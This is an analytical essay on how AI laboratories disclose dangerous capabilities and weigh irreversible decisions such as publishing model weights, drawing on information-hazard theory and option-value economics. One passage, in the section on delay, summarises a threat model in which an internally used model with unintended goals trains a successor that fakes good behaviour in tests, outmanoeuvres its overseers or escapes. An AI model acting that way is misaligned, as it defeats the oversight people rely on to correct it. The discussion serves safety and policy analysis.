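# Disclosing dangerous AI capabilities and making public decisions that cannot be undone

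## What does a laboratory disclose when it discloses a dangerous capability?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. When a test reveals such an ability, the company has to decide how much to tell, whom to tell, and who may use the model. "Disclosure" here covers anything from a one-line announcement to the release of a model that anyone can download.

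A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current ability. Its weights are the learned numbers that let it process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Because the weights capture what the model has learned, other people who obtain them can reuse or modify the model (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests, so the developer can later change the model or cut off a user. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back.

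A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable large-scale harm, through misuse or through the model's own actions, but the term has no sharp boundary. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts to propose an early-warning system for capabilities that are "dual-use", meaning usable for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The paper takes its working definition from a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which listed three abilities: helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. Many of the experts complained that such definitions were too vague. A company that cannot tell what counts may report everything to avoid liability, or hold back for fear that legal protection does not cover its case.

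An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers use the results to apply a safety framework, a published set of rules for which safeguards a model needs given its abilities. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those rules require stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the twelve companies it lists as having frameworks, nine use capability thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold when its abilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before deployment. A model reaches the Critical threshold when its abilities open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards must then be in place during development.

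A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It normally accompanies a product, but Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview without selling the model, which has a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws. This was the first time Anthropic had done so, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

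Suppose a laboratory is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a serious flaw in a software library that thousands of programs use to open image files. The flaw is a zero-day vulnerability, meaning that the people who could fix it do not know it exists. The laboratory now knows two dangerous things. The first is the flaw, which the library's maintainers can repair once they hear of it. The second is that a model can find flaws like this one, which will still be true after any repair.

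### What the laboratory can hand over

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, advises researchers to think of a piece of work as separable parts (the insight, the data, the model, the code, a user interface) and to choose a degree of openness for each. For a dangerous capability the parts run, roughly, from the least revealing to the most:

| What the laboratory discloses | Who can use it, and for what | What an attacker or a rival gets |
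|---|---|---|
| That the model reached a threshold ("High for cybersecurity") | Governments and software firms can prepare for more attacks. The public learns that the company's stricter rules now apply. | Confirmation that the goal is reachable |
| Test scores (say, flaws in 40 of 100 test programs) | Researchers can compare models and follow the trend. Legislators can judge the size of the problem. | A mark to beat, and a hint about which jobs are worth giving to a model |
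| Sample results (the library flaw, with the model's account of it) | The maintainers can repair the library. Independent experts can confirm that the flaw is real. | A target, until users install the repair |
| The method (the tasks, tools and instructions that brought the ability out) | Other developers can run the same test on their own models. Outside evaluators can look for mistakes. | A way to bring out the same ability in a comparable model |
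| Access to the model (security teams, or all customers, give it code to search) | Defenders can find and repair more flaws. Vetted researchers can test the claim directly. | The same search, for anyone who obtains an account, until the developer closes it |
| The weights | Anyone can study, adapt and privately run the model, including people who could never afford to train one. | A model whose safeguards they can strip out and whose use nobody can monitor |

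The order is only rough because disclosures also differ in how long they stay dangerous. On the day of discovery, the details of one unrepaired flaw may be more useful to a criminal than a hosted model that refuses most harmful requests. A month later, if users have installed the repair, those details are nearly useless, but the method and the weights can still be used.

The first row is also ambiguous, because "our model reached the threshold" can mean either that the laboratory saw the model demonstrate the capability or that it could not show the model lacked it. Readers cannot tell which from the announcement alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, acknowledges that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025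 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

More detail solves that problem but adds risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what a company might tell outside evaluators about its internal tests into three grades. The minimal grade consists of assertions about the tests, including any conflicting results. The substantial grade adds a description of the method, sample sizes and confidence intervals. The comprehensive grade includes full internal reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Transcripts let an evaluator catch a wrong method or a misleading result, but they may also contain hazardous information, so the paper proposes redaction, non-disclosure agreements and limiting the riskiest reports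 to evaluators with strong security. In the library case, the laboratory could redact the library's name and the location of the flaw and leave most of the transcript readable. The substantial grade seems to offer the best balance, because sample sizes and confidence intervals give a sceptical reader a lot of information but almost none that would help an attacker.

Specialists worry most about disclosing methods. The Singapore document distinguishes testing for a dangerous capability from techniques that elicit more of it, and warns that these techniques could be sensitive to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on exchanges among government AI safety institutes, puts detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area" even when the recipient is an allied government body.

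### Who hears about it

In software, researchers tell the affected parties first. Someone who finds a flaw in the library reports it privately to the maintainers and publishes later, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The Partnership on AI observes that many AI capabilities have no equivalent of the maintainer. Its example is realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that nobody can fix. The laboratory in the library case has the same problem with half of what it knows. It can report the flaw to the library's maintainers, but the ability to find such flaws concerns the maintainers of every library, and there is no single place to report it to all of them.

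*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a central place to report dangerous capabilities. Finders (the developer, hired evaluators, independent researchers) would report to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government, which would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders. Among the defenders, governments could check how vulnerable the electricity grid is, order tests of comparable models, or press the developer to protect its weights from theft. Other developers could look for the same capability in their own models. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to host a model, and security firms could work with the developer to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems.

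Companies have reasons not to share evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments or each other. They worry that a government office will leak their trade secrets, and they are unsure whether antitrust law lets them compare test results with competitors. In some fields, confirming a capability could be a crime, for example if the only way to prove that a model can design a controlled substance is to make it. Companies therefore make weak commitments to governments. Google DeepMind's framework says the company "aims" to share relevant information with authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that arrangement at 50 per cent because the company decides what to share and has not committed to publishing evaluation reports.

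Vetted researchers are an audience between the officials and the public. Each additional researcher makes it more likely that someone will find a problem or an error, but also that someone will leak what was disclosed. Vetting them takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

### How a true warning can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its vocabulary. An information hazard, in the definition of Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can do damage too, but he sets it aside. He then sorts the hazards by what travels:

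- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the library case it is the location of the flaw.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the thought of using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that the mere demonstration that something is possible makes it likelier that others will replicate it. Here it is the news that a model can find serious flaws unaided.
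- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces a long search, and anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens it. Here it is the remark that image-handling libraries turned out to be surprisingly weak.

He lists three further modes that matter less here: a template that others imitate, a signal about the speaker, and a vivid presentation that evokes undesirable mental states.

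The attention hazard makes it hard to warn the public responsibly, because even a true and well-meant warning can show attackers where to look. Suppose the laboratory keeps the flaw secret and tells the public only that its model found a serious problem in a library for opening images. A skilled attacker now knows which few libraries to examine, while the maintainers of the other libraries know only that they should be worried. Bostrom makes the general point that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that defenders have time to act only while attackers do not know that the capability exists or do not have a model that has it. Once the public has been warned, defenders have time only while attackers lack such a model.

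A warning about a dangerous capability gives away more when the capability is surprising. Any competent attacker already knows that AI models can find serious software flaws. The 2024 proposal cites research in which teams of AI agents exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in some real systems, and Bengio and colleagues mention a Google agent called Big Sleep that reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. Attackers may still benefit from learning the size of a sudden jump in ability, and each new unrepaired flaw is as hazardous as ever. For software, a general warning is therefore probably much less dangerous than the details of an unrepaired flaw, though the balance could be different in biology.

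Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, which he considers a rather dull book, became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. A laboratory that conspicuously withholds a model likewise gives adversaries reason to think the model is valuable.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effect, and two of his classes are easily confused. An enemy hazard is information that strengthens an enemy, while a competitiveness hazard is information that merely strengthens a competitor, as when intellectual property is lost. Publishing a laboratory's method may create both hazards, so if the laboratory withholds it, outsiders cannot easily tell which hazard was the reason. The Partnership on AI lists among its foreseeable failures a company that protects its intellectual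 property "under the guise of social responsibility". Calling something an "information hazard" therefore does not establish that it should be withheld. Bostrom's paper catalogues the hazards without measuring how common or serious they are, and he says that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

### The case for telling

Defenders who know about a dangerous capability can prepare for it, and they can often use it themselves, since a model that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for a maintainer. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes an invented scenario in which a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and tells the government coordinator. Agencies then use the model to locate the weaknesses and get them repaired. A year later a hostile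 state builds an equally capable model, attacks, and achieves very little. The scenario proves nothing, and its one-year lead is generous. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A shorter lead is a reason to tell defenders sooner and to tell more of them. Most people who maintain software libraries belong to no vetted group, so only a public notice will reach them.

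Outsiders can also check what they can see. A company can gain from making its model sound either formidable or safe, so its word is weak evidence of either. Checking is rare even in academic work on the subject. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none with evidence that outsiders had repeated, audited or attacked its main result. This was a small pilot coded by one person, and Navaie's confidence interval allows a true rate as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low. The library's maintainers can confirm the flaw themselves, but outsiders have to trust the company about a score of 40 out of 100 on a private test.

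Disclosure also matters to the people who bear the risk. Anyone whose computer opens image files has a stake in whether the laboratory sells this model and whether it trains a stronger one next year, but they cannot consent or object to something they have not heard of. Vague alarm does not help them much. The US congressman Ted Lieu told Politico that being "scared of frontier models" was not enough for him to legislate on, and that he would need to know what harm he was trying to stop. Bostrom, who catalogues the dangers of spreading information, also gives an argument for disclosure. He argues that norms of truthful reporting are precious and fragile, and that each convenient exception weakens them. He calls that risk a norm hazard and thinks it may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising policy of openness.

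What the public is entitled to know overlaps only partly with what an attacker wants to know. To form a view about the laboratory's next model, a citizen needs to know which threshold this one reached, how it scored, how sure the testers are and what safeguards it has. An attacker would want to know where the flaw is, but that wouldn't help the citizen judge the next model.

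## Why does an irreversible release need a different test from an ordinary product launch?

A carmaker that discovers a brake fault after launch can write to the owners, replace the part and compensate the people it injured. Some of those injuries are permanent, but the fault stops causing accidents once garages repair the cars. A firm that can correct mistakes as they come to light can reasonably launch when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs.

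The laboratory whose model found the flaw in the image library would be in a worse position if it published the model's weights. Criminals could download them and use the model to break into hospitals. The laboratory would not know who held copies, so it could not recall them. It could publish a safer version, but the criminals would keep the old one. The hospitals would have bought nothing from the laboratory and had no say in the release. They might also be unable to prove which model the criminals used, which would make compensation unlikely.

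A company that counts only its own gains and losses will release too readily, because the harm falls on outsiders. Pollution poses the same problem, and a tax or a liability rule can reduce it. Irreversibility is a separate problem that remains even if the company cares about everyone equally, because it can't use what it learns after the release to reverse the decision.

### What the laboratory can take back

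Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. It is more useful to treat reversibility as a matter of degree, as the forum essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* does. An action is reversible to the extent that its effects would fade if people stopped sustaining them, or that people could undo them by trying. On that view, five decisions open to a laboratory compare as follows:

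| Decision | How the laboratory can withdraw it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Close accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off | Whatever users obtained while they had access, including any software flaws they found |
| Published weights | Delete its own download page and stop supporting the model | Every downloaded copy, with whatever alterations people have made |
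| Published method | Retract the paper and remove the code | What readers learned, and the models they have already built with it |
| Public statement | Correct it | The news that the capability exists or, if the statement was false, doubts about the next one |
| Public promise | Revise it or break it | Decisions that other people made because they relied on it |

The age of a release also matters. Nobody can take back the weights of a language model released several years ago, but the remaining copies matter less now because newer models are more capable and defenders know what the old one can do.

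Hosted access is the most reversible of the five, but only while the laboratory controls the model. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, Commey (2026) notes that a well-funded adversary may steal the weights or distil the hosted model by training a copy on its outputs. Commey counts unrecallable losses separately from day-to-day misuse, with a baseline value that is positive for open weights and zero for hosted access. Commey also varies the hosted value, because a break-in at the provider or a simultaneous failure of many services could also do lasting damage.

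Irreversibility counts against publishing a model's weights, but it is part of what makes a public promise useful, because making a promise means giving up some freedom on purpose. A laboratory can still revoke its promise with a press release, but the promise is worthless if everyone expects the laboratory to do so.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, economists studying land use worked out how to account for irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth undeveloped. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who leave a forest standing can still build the road next year, but once they build it they cannot get the same forest back. Preserving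 the forest therefore lets them use what they learn in the meantime. If they plan as though the average outcome were certain, they overlook this advantage and build too often. Henry showed that this holds even for planners who are indifferent to risk.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. Environmental economists call this "quasi-option value" because they use "option value" for something else. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Delay therefore gains nothing if further study cannot reduce the uncertainty.

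In an invented example, a laboratory believes its new model has a 0.8 probability of being harmless and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Releasing a harmless model brings a benefit of 30, while releasing a harmful one causes a loss of 100. Waiting for a test cuts the benefit to 27.

| Option | If the model is harmless | If the model is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 30 | −100 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
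| Wait for a perfect test | 27 | 0 | 21.6 |
| Wait for a test that misses 30% of harmful models | 27 | −30 on average | 21.6 − 6 = 15.6 |
| Host the model now and withdraw it if it does harm | 30 | −10 | 24 − 2 = 22 |

Publishing the weights now has a positive expected value, so it passes the carmaker's test. It is still a poor decision, because waiting for the perfect test has more than five times the expected value. The delay lowers the expected value by 2.4, but the test avoids an expected loss of 20.

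Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define option value as the advantage of waiting and learning over waiting and learning nothing. They wrote to correct an economist who had confused it with the overall advantage of waiting. If the laboratory waited just as long but published without learning anything, it would get 21.6 − 20 = 1.6, so the option value here is 20. Option value can never be negative, because nobody is obliged to act on new information. The overall advantage of waiting over publishing today is 17.6 here, but it can be negative. If the chance of harm were only 1 per cent, publishing now would be worth 28.7 and waiting for the perfect test 26.7, so the laboratory should publish at once, even though it could never recall the weights. The break-even chance is about 3 per cent. Arrow and Fisher accepted such cases. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, they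 say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then balances against the costs in the usual way.

With a 20 per cent chance of harm, waiting for a test would be slightly better than publishing now even if the test caught only 13 per cent of harmful models. This generously assumes that the test never rejects a harmless model. If the test in the third row also rejected one harmless model in four, the value of waiting for it would fall from 15.6 to 10.2.

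The hosted release is the best option, but it is only slightly better than the perfect test, and only if the laboratory notices harm early. The perfect test would be better if the loss before withdrawal were more than 12. It would also be better if withdrawal failed completely in more than about one in 45 of the harmful cases, for example because thieves had taken the weights, since the loss in those cases would again be 100. But laboratories do not have perfect tests, and the hosted release is better than the imperfect test until the loss before withdrawal reaches 42.

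A laboratory that plans to host the model anyway would do slightly worse by waiting for the imperfect test. It would get 21 instead of 22, because it would give up 2.4 in benefits to avoid 1.4 in expected losses. So a delay that makes sense before publishing a model's weights can be a mistake before hosting the same model.

A hosted release works as a pilot. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot as a third choice besides committing and waiting. The firm pays a limited cost, learns something it could not learn by waiting, and commits only if the result is good. The paper also repeats a warning from the investment literature that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to choose later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision still to make. For a hosted model, this means someone at the laboratory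 must watch for harm and be willing to switch off a product that customers are paying for. If nobody would do that in practice, the figure of 22 has no basis.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more situations than economists had recognised, but that this effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Option value can also be a minor part of the decision. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary disputes about what the forests were worth. The same may be true of AI. The decision can depend on whether a model has a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and the theory of option value does not help anyone estimate that chance.

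### What economists found when they applied this to AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Society learns about the risk as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

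A sector should switch when its extra output today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. That expected loss is the current chance that the disaster strikes, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the discounted value of the lost output and the lasting damage. Sectors with small potential damage therefore switch early, and the others follow as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up.

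The most surprising result is that when potential damages are large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Its benefits also grow so quickly that a short delay barely reduces their long-run total. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output gained.

Acemoglu and Lensman also give a numerical example, which assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead, an expected wait of twenty years if it does, damages between one and five times a sector's output, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot go back to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. The estimated chance of disaster falls slowly, from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after twenty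 years without one. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right values. The model also concerns the spread of a technology through a whole economy, so it cannot be used to work out how many weeks a laboratory should hold back one AI model. Their finding about incentives carries over more easily. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt first.

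Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that harms come to light as time passes. He calls this "lab learning" because it implies that society can discover the harms without using the technology. He assumes instead that only real use reveals them, and that wider use reveals them sooner. In the first period of his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. If harm shows up, the planner can scale back in the second period, provided that adoption is reversible.

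Suppose AI brings a benefit of 30 and, if harmful, a damage of 130, so that a harmful system again nets −100. The chance of harm is 30 per cent, and the planner values the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. Full adoption loses 9 on average in the first period, because the benefit is 30 and the expected damage is 39. But it also reveals with certainty whether the system is harmful. If it is not, which has a 70 per cent chance, the planner gains another 30 in the next period. The expected value of that gain today is 18.9 (0.7 × 0.9 × 30). The total is 9.9, so the planner should adopt fully despite the expected loss in the first period.

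Gans also finds a precautionary motive when adoption is irreversible. On the same figures, full adoption in the first period is right only if the chance of harm is below about 14 per cent. Because planners can learn from use, an optimist who would otherwise have adopted everywhere at once holds back to see what happens, while a pessimist who would otherwise have adopted nothing may adopt a little to find out.

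The two papers therefore differ on how people learn. Both find that irreversibility is a reason for caution, and Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption for simplicity. Economists had already had this argument about land. Fisher and Hanemann observed in 1985 that an oil company must drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast, whereas biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down. They thought most cases were more like the forest. They added that where development does produce the information, much depends on how much development it takes, because the whole oilfield need not be built if the first few wells settle the matter.

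Gans expects laboratory tests to work well where laboratory conditions match those outside, and badly where the result depends on how people respond. Dangerous AI capabilities involve both situations. A developer can privately measure how many software flaws its model finds, but not how quickly thousands of volunteer maintainers will install repairs or which uses criminals will think of. This favours staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and observes the results at each stage, as long as the early stages are reversible.

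Releasing a model to learn from its use is much less attractive when the first sign of harm could be a catastrophe. Gans mainly discusses job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and says these harms have recent precedents. A society can learn from a few small frauds and then respond, but it should not plan to find out through use whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back. The firm may ignore some of the harm to others or capture an outsized share of the gains, and the regulator does not know exactly what the firm wants or what it privately knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the technology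 can grow in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence comes in. The cap works because it stops a reckless firm while leaving a firm with worrying private information free to go more slowly.

They also prove that, among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later if it had not bound itself in advance. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the cap, and it does not show where to set the cap. The result still counts against making a single decision to release everything or nothing.

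### The case against delay

Delay also causes irreversible losses. While the laboratory tests its model, attackers may exploit flaws that other people would have found with it. People who would have benefited this year cannot recover the lost time. In *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts about AI, makes the more radical claim that holding models back from the public can increase the risk of the worst outcomes.

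Laboratories use new models internally before they sell them, including for AI research. Suppose a model becomes able to do this research alone and builds a more capable successor. If the first model has goals that its makers did not intend, or serves a small group of people, it can pass on those goals or that loyalty. The successor may then be capable of taking over. A safety check before its public release will probably come too late, because the successor may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who decide on its release, or escape. The company will also be under competitive pressure to release it. On this account, the irreversible step is letting the first model run the research, which a rule about public release does not cover.

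But delaying the public release widens the gap between what the laboratory has and what everyone else has seen. The note argues that this leaves society less able to understand and react to the technology and concentrates power in the company. Outside researchers cannot use the best models for safety work, and the public cannot use them to reason and coordinate better. The note's guess is that giving access to a few selected partners misses most of these benefits. It recommends that developers not delay public deployment unless they also slow down development and internal use.

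The note applies this to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since 24 February 2026 but had not released to the public four months later. The author tentatively believes Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level was quite low and the downsides of delay seemed greater.

The same note also gives serious arguments for delaying or restricting release. Delay probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the short term once models become dangerous enough. Biological weapons may be a better case for restriction than cyberattacks, because defence is harder and a model can refuse biological requests without depriving defenders of much. Public release also lets competitors use the model in their own AI research or distil it, which speeds up the whole field. The note calls this plausibly the biggest drawback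 of public deployment, but its guess is that the benefits outweigh it.

The argument is persuasive against a delay that changes nothing inside the laboratory, at least where the aim is to prevent an AI takeover. It is weaker on misuse. The author does not estimate the harm that an early release of Mythos might have caused, and describes the conclusions as tentative. The argument also gives little support for publishing weights. Developers host all the recent models it discusses, and most of the benefits it lists come from using a model, which hosting allows. In the invented example, too, hosting the model now was better than waiting for a test, but publishing the weights now was the worst of the four options.

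### When waiting is irreversible too

The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy. A government may spend money it can never recover if it acts early, or allow irreversible warming if it waits. The OECD says that an analyst calculating option value in such cases has to include the damage done by waiting.

In the invented example, suppose that while the laboratory waits, attackers using a different model exploit flaws that the public would have repaired. Publishing the weights now becomes better than waiting for the imperfect test if the expected damage is more than 11.6, and better than waiting for even the perfect test if it is more than 17.6. Both amounts are large next to a total benefit of 30, but not absurd. The calculation would change again if a rival were about to publish an equivalent model anyway. Hosting the model now remains the best option throughout, because defenders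 can start work and the laboratory can still change its mind.

A pause in AI development is no safer than the AI models in use during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how to pace AI development, compares pausing early for safety research with continuing to build and pausing later. A later pause can be better if stronger AI models make the research more productive and if knowledge gained early would have gone out of date. But delaying the pause leaves the earlier AI models less protected, and the stronger ones may be dangerous during the pause. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results never go out of date, the early pause is best. Determining whether either condition holds for AI safety research requires empirical evidence that the mathematical model does not provide.

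In its bare form, the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause serious and irreversible harm until someone has shown that the action is safe. It would therefore forbid Anthropic both from releasing Mythos, because nobody can rule out a disastrous misuse, and from keeping it for its own research, because nobody can rule out the takeover that the AI Futures Project fears. The principle could decide between these choices if one of them counted as doing nothing, but a company that goes on using a powerful model every day is also taking an action.

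Choosing between release and delay requires a plan for learning more, as well as estimates of how likely each harm is, how large it is and how much of it people could reverse. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay can only be better than acting now if one expects to have better information later, or expects the action itself to become more beneficial. A laboratory that wants to delay should therefore be able to say what it hopes to find out, by what date, and which result would make it release the model. Otherwise it accepts the harms of delay without a plan to use what it learns.

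Publishing a model's weights should require stronger evidence than delaying release for another month. The harm from a delay usually builds up gradually, and the laboratory can stop adding to it on any day by releasing the model, but it cannot take back weights it has published. This argument is weaker if the laboratory keeps renewing the delay, or if defenders needed the model during that month.

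## Does holding back help if someone else will release the same thing?

A laboratory that withholds a model's weights gives up the benefits of publishing them. If another company publishes an equally capable model a month later, criminals get what they wanted anyway, and the laboratory has prevented a month of harm at most. Sometimes this is a good reason to publish, but it is easy to abuse because any developer can use the others as an excuse.

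### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the extra risk a release creates, given what people can already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a test of marginal risk for models with published weights. The analyst first names a threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and works out how much of that harm already happens and how society defends against it. The analyst then estimates how much harm the model adds and how easily defenders could adapt, and should state the assumptions behind the estimate.

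Suppose the laboratory wants to publish the weights of the model that found the flaw in the image library. Suppose also that criminals using existing tools find 20 serious flaws a year in such libraries, and that maintainers repair 15 in time and criminals exploit the other 5. With the new model, criminals would find 40. If maintainers still repaired three-quarters in time, criminals would exploit 10 a year, 5 more than without the release. But if maintainers used the model too and repaired 36 in time, criminals would exploit 4, one fewer than without the release. To claim that the marginal risk is low, the laboratory has to estimate the baseline, the added ability and the defenders' response. The defenders' response is the hardest to estimate because it depends on volunteers who have never used the model.

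Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let non-experts produce such images of a particular person and good defences seemed hard to find.

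The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. It rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since tested much stronger models, and in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing.

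Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those studies did not establish whether open models increased the danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline. The lack of such comparisons is not evidence that a developer's own release is safe.

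The answer can depend on what the release is compared with. Even if an open model is no more capable than a hosted model that anyone can already pay to use, publishing it removes some obstacles, because the hosted model refuses some requests and its developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues add that hosted safeguards also fail, so an analyst should check how well they work before counting them as protection. They do not offer their test as a complete rule for release decisions, since it does not weigh benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

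### How small additions accumulate

Suppose a novice could do serious damage with any model that scores 60 on some test, and the best model available for download scores 40. Every company follows a rule that it may publish a model scoring up to 5 points above the best one available. Five releases, each 4 points better than the last, bring the score to 60 without any company breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

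Scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show how small the steps between models can be. On its index of general capability, the open model Qwen3 from July 2025 scores 145.8, DeepSeek V3.2 from December scores 146.5, and Kimi K2.5 from January 2026 scores 148.2. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, both from April, score 149.9 and 151.6. Each step is less than 2 points, which is well within the uncertainty of a single score, but the steps add up to almost 6 points. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8. The index does not measure danger, but a developer that compared each model only with the one before would have seen almost no change each time.

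*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, warns about this pattern and recommends considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer could decide not to publish the weights of any model above a set level of ability, whatever other companies have done. This limit prevents less harm once a rival has published a model above it, so it works best if many developers adopt it before anyone reaches that level.

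*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* instead reserves the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones. An open model that always stayed a few months behind the best closed models would never receive those checks, however capable it became.

### What a rival does to the calculation

In the invented example from the discussion of irreversibility, publishing the weights now is worth 4 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 21.6. The difference is mostly because the test avoids a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 20.

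Suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model during the wait with probability *q*. The laboratory can no longer be sure of avoiding that loss, so waiting is worth 21.6 − 20*q*. Waiting is still better than publishing now until *q* reaches 0.88. If the laboratory has only the imperfect test, which misses 30 per cent of harmful models, the break-even probability is about 0.83. Publishing first is therefore justified only if the rival is very likely to publish during the wait.

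The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The rival's model does as much damage as the laboratory's would have done, and a second copy adds nothing.
- If the model is harmless, the rival's release does not change the benefit.
- The laboratory's choice does not affect what the rival does. In practice, publishing may encourage others to publish, and waiting may persuade some of them to wait.
- The rival is as likely to publish a harmful model as a harmless one. A rival that tests its models would be less likely to publish in the cases that matter, so *q* should be the chance of publication given that the model is harmful.

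The assumption about equal damage matters most. If defenders use the wait to repair software, the rival's model will do less damage when it is released. Suppose the repairs reduce the damage from 100 to 60. Waiting is then worth 21.6 − 12*q*, so the laboratory should still wait even if the rival is certain to publish, because waiting is worth 9.6 in that case.

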